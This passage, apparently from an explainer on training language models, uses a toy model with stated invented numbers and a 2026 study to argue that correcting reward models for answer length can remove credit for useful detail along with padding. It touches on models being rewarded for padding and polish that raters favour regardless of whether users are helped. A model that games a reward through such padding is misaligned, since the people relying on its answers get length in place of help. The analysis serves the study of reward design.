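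$$\text{rating}=u+d+p,\qquad \text{outcome}=u+gd-0.5p$$

where $g$ is how much detail helps. Removing the effect of length leaves $u$ alone, so the corrected reward ignores detail as well as padding. The table shows the average gain in outcome from keeping the best of 16 answers.

| How the developer picks the best answer | Detail helps somewhat ($g=1$) | Detail helps a lot ($g=2$) |
|---|---|---|
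| Ratings | +1.53 | +2.55 |
| Ratings with length removed | +1.77 | +1.77 |
| Outcomes | +2.65 | +4.05 |

These numbers are invented, but they show that the correction can help or harm. When the benefit of detail is only a little greater than the harm from padding, the correction improves the results slightly. When detail matters a lot, as it might for someone with a complicated medical question, the correction makes them worse. The ratings are identical in both columns, so a developer can't tell from them which case applies.

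Real raters notice some padding. If they reward useful detail more than filler, a reward corrected for length still favours answers with more useful detail in the same number of words. But that preference comes from the raters, because the correction depends only on length. In the cake example, the note about glass pans and the formula for the area of a circle might each take 20 words. The correction would lower the reward equally for both, although only the note might save the cake.

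Written feedback from people can also help a reward model judge quality more precisely. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used such feedback to train a reward model, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on its scores. Four AI judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a comparison model by an average margin of 12.9%, even though the answers were shorter. Extra length can't explain their preference, but other kinds of polish could, and nobody tested whether the answers helped a user.

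A developer could combine the two approaches by running a small random-length study for each common type of request and using the results to set the size of the correction. If longer answers helped with medical questions but only slowed people down on simple facts, the developer could reduce the reward for length on simple facts but not on medical questions. This method needs far fewer outcomes than training on them directly, because the developer only has to estimate an average for each type of request. However, the correction would still not distinguish between detail the patient needed and detail they didn't within a medical answer.
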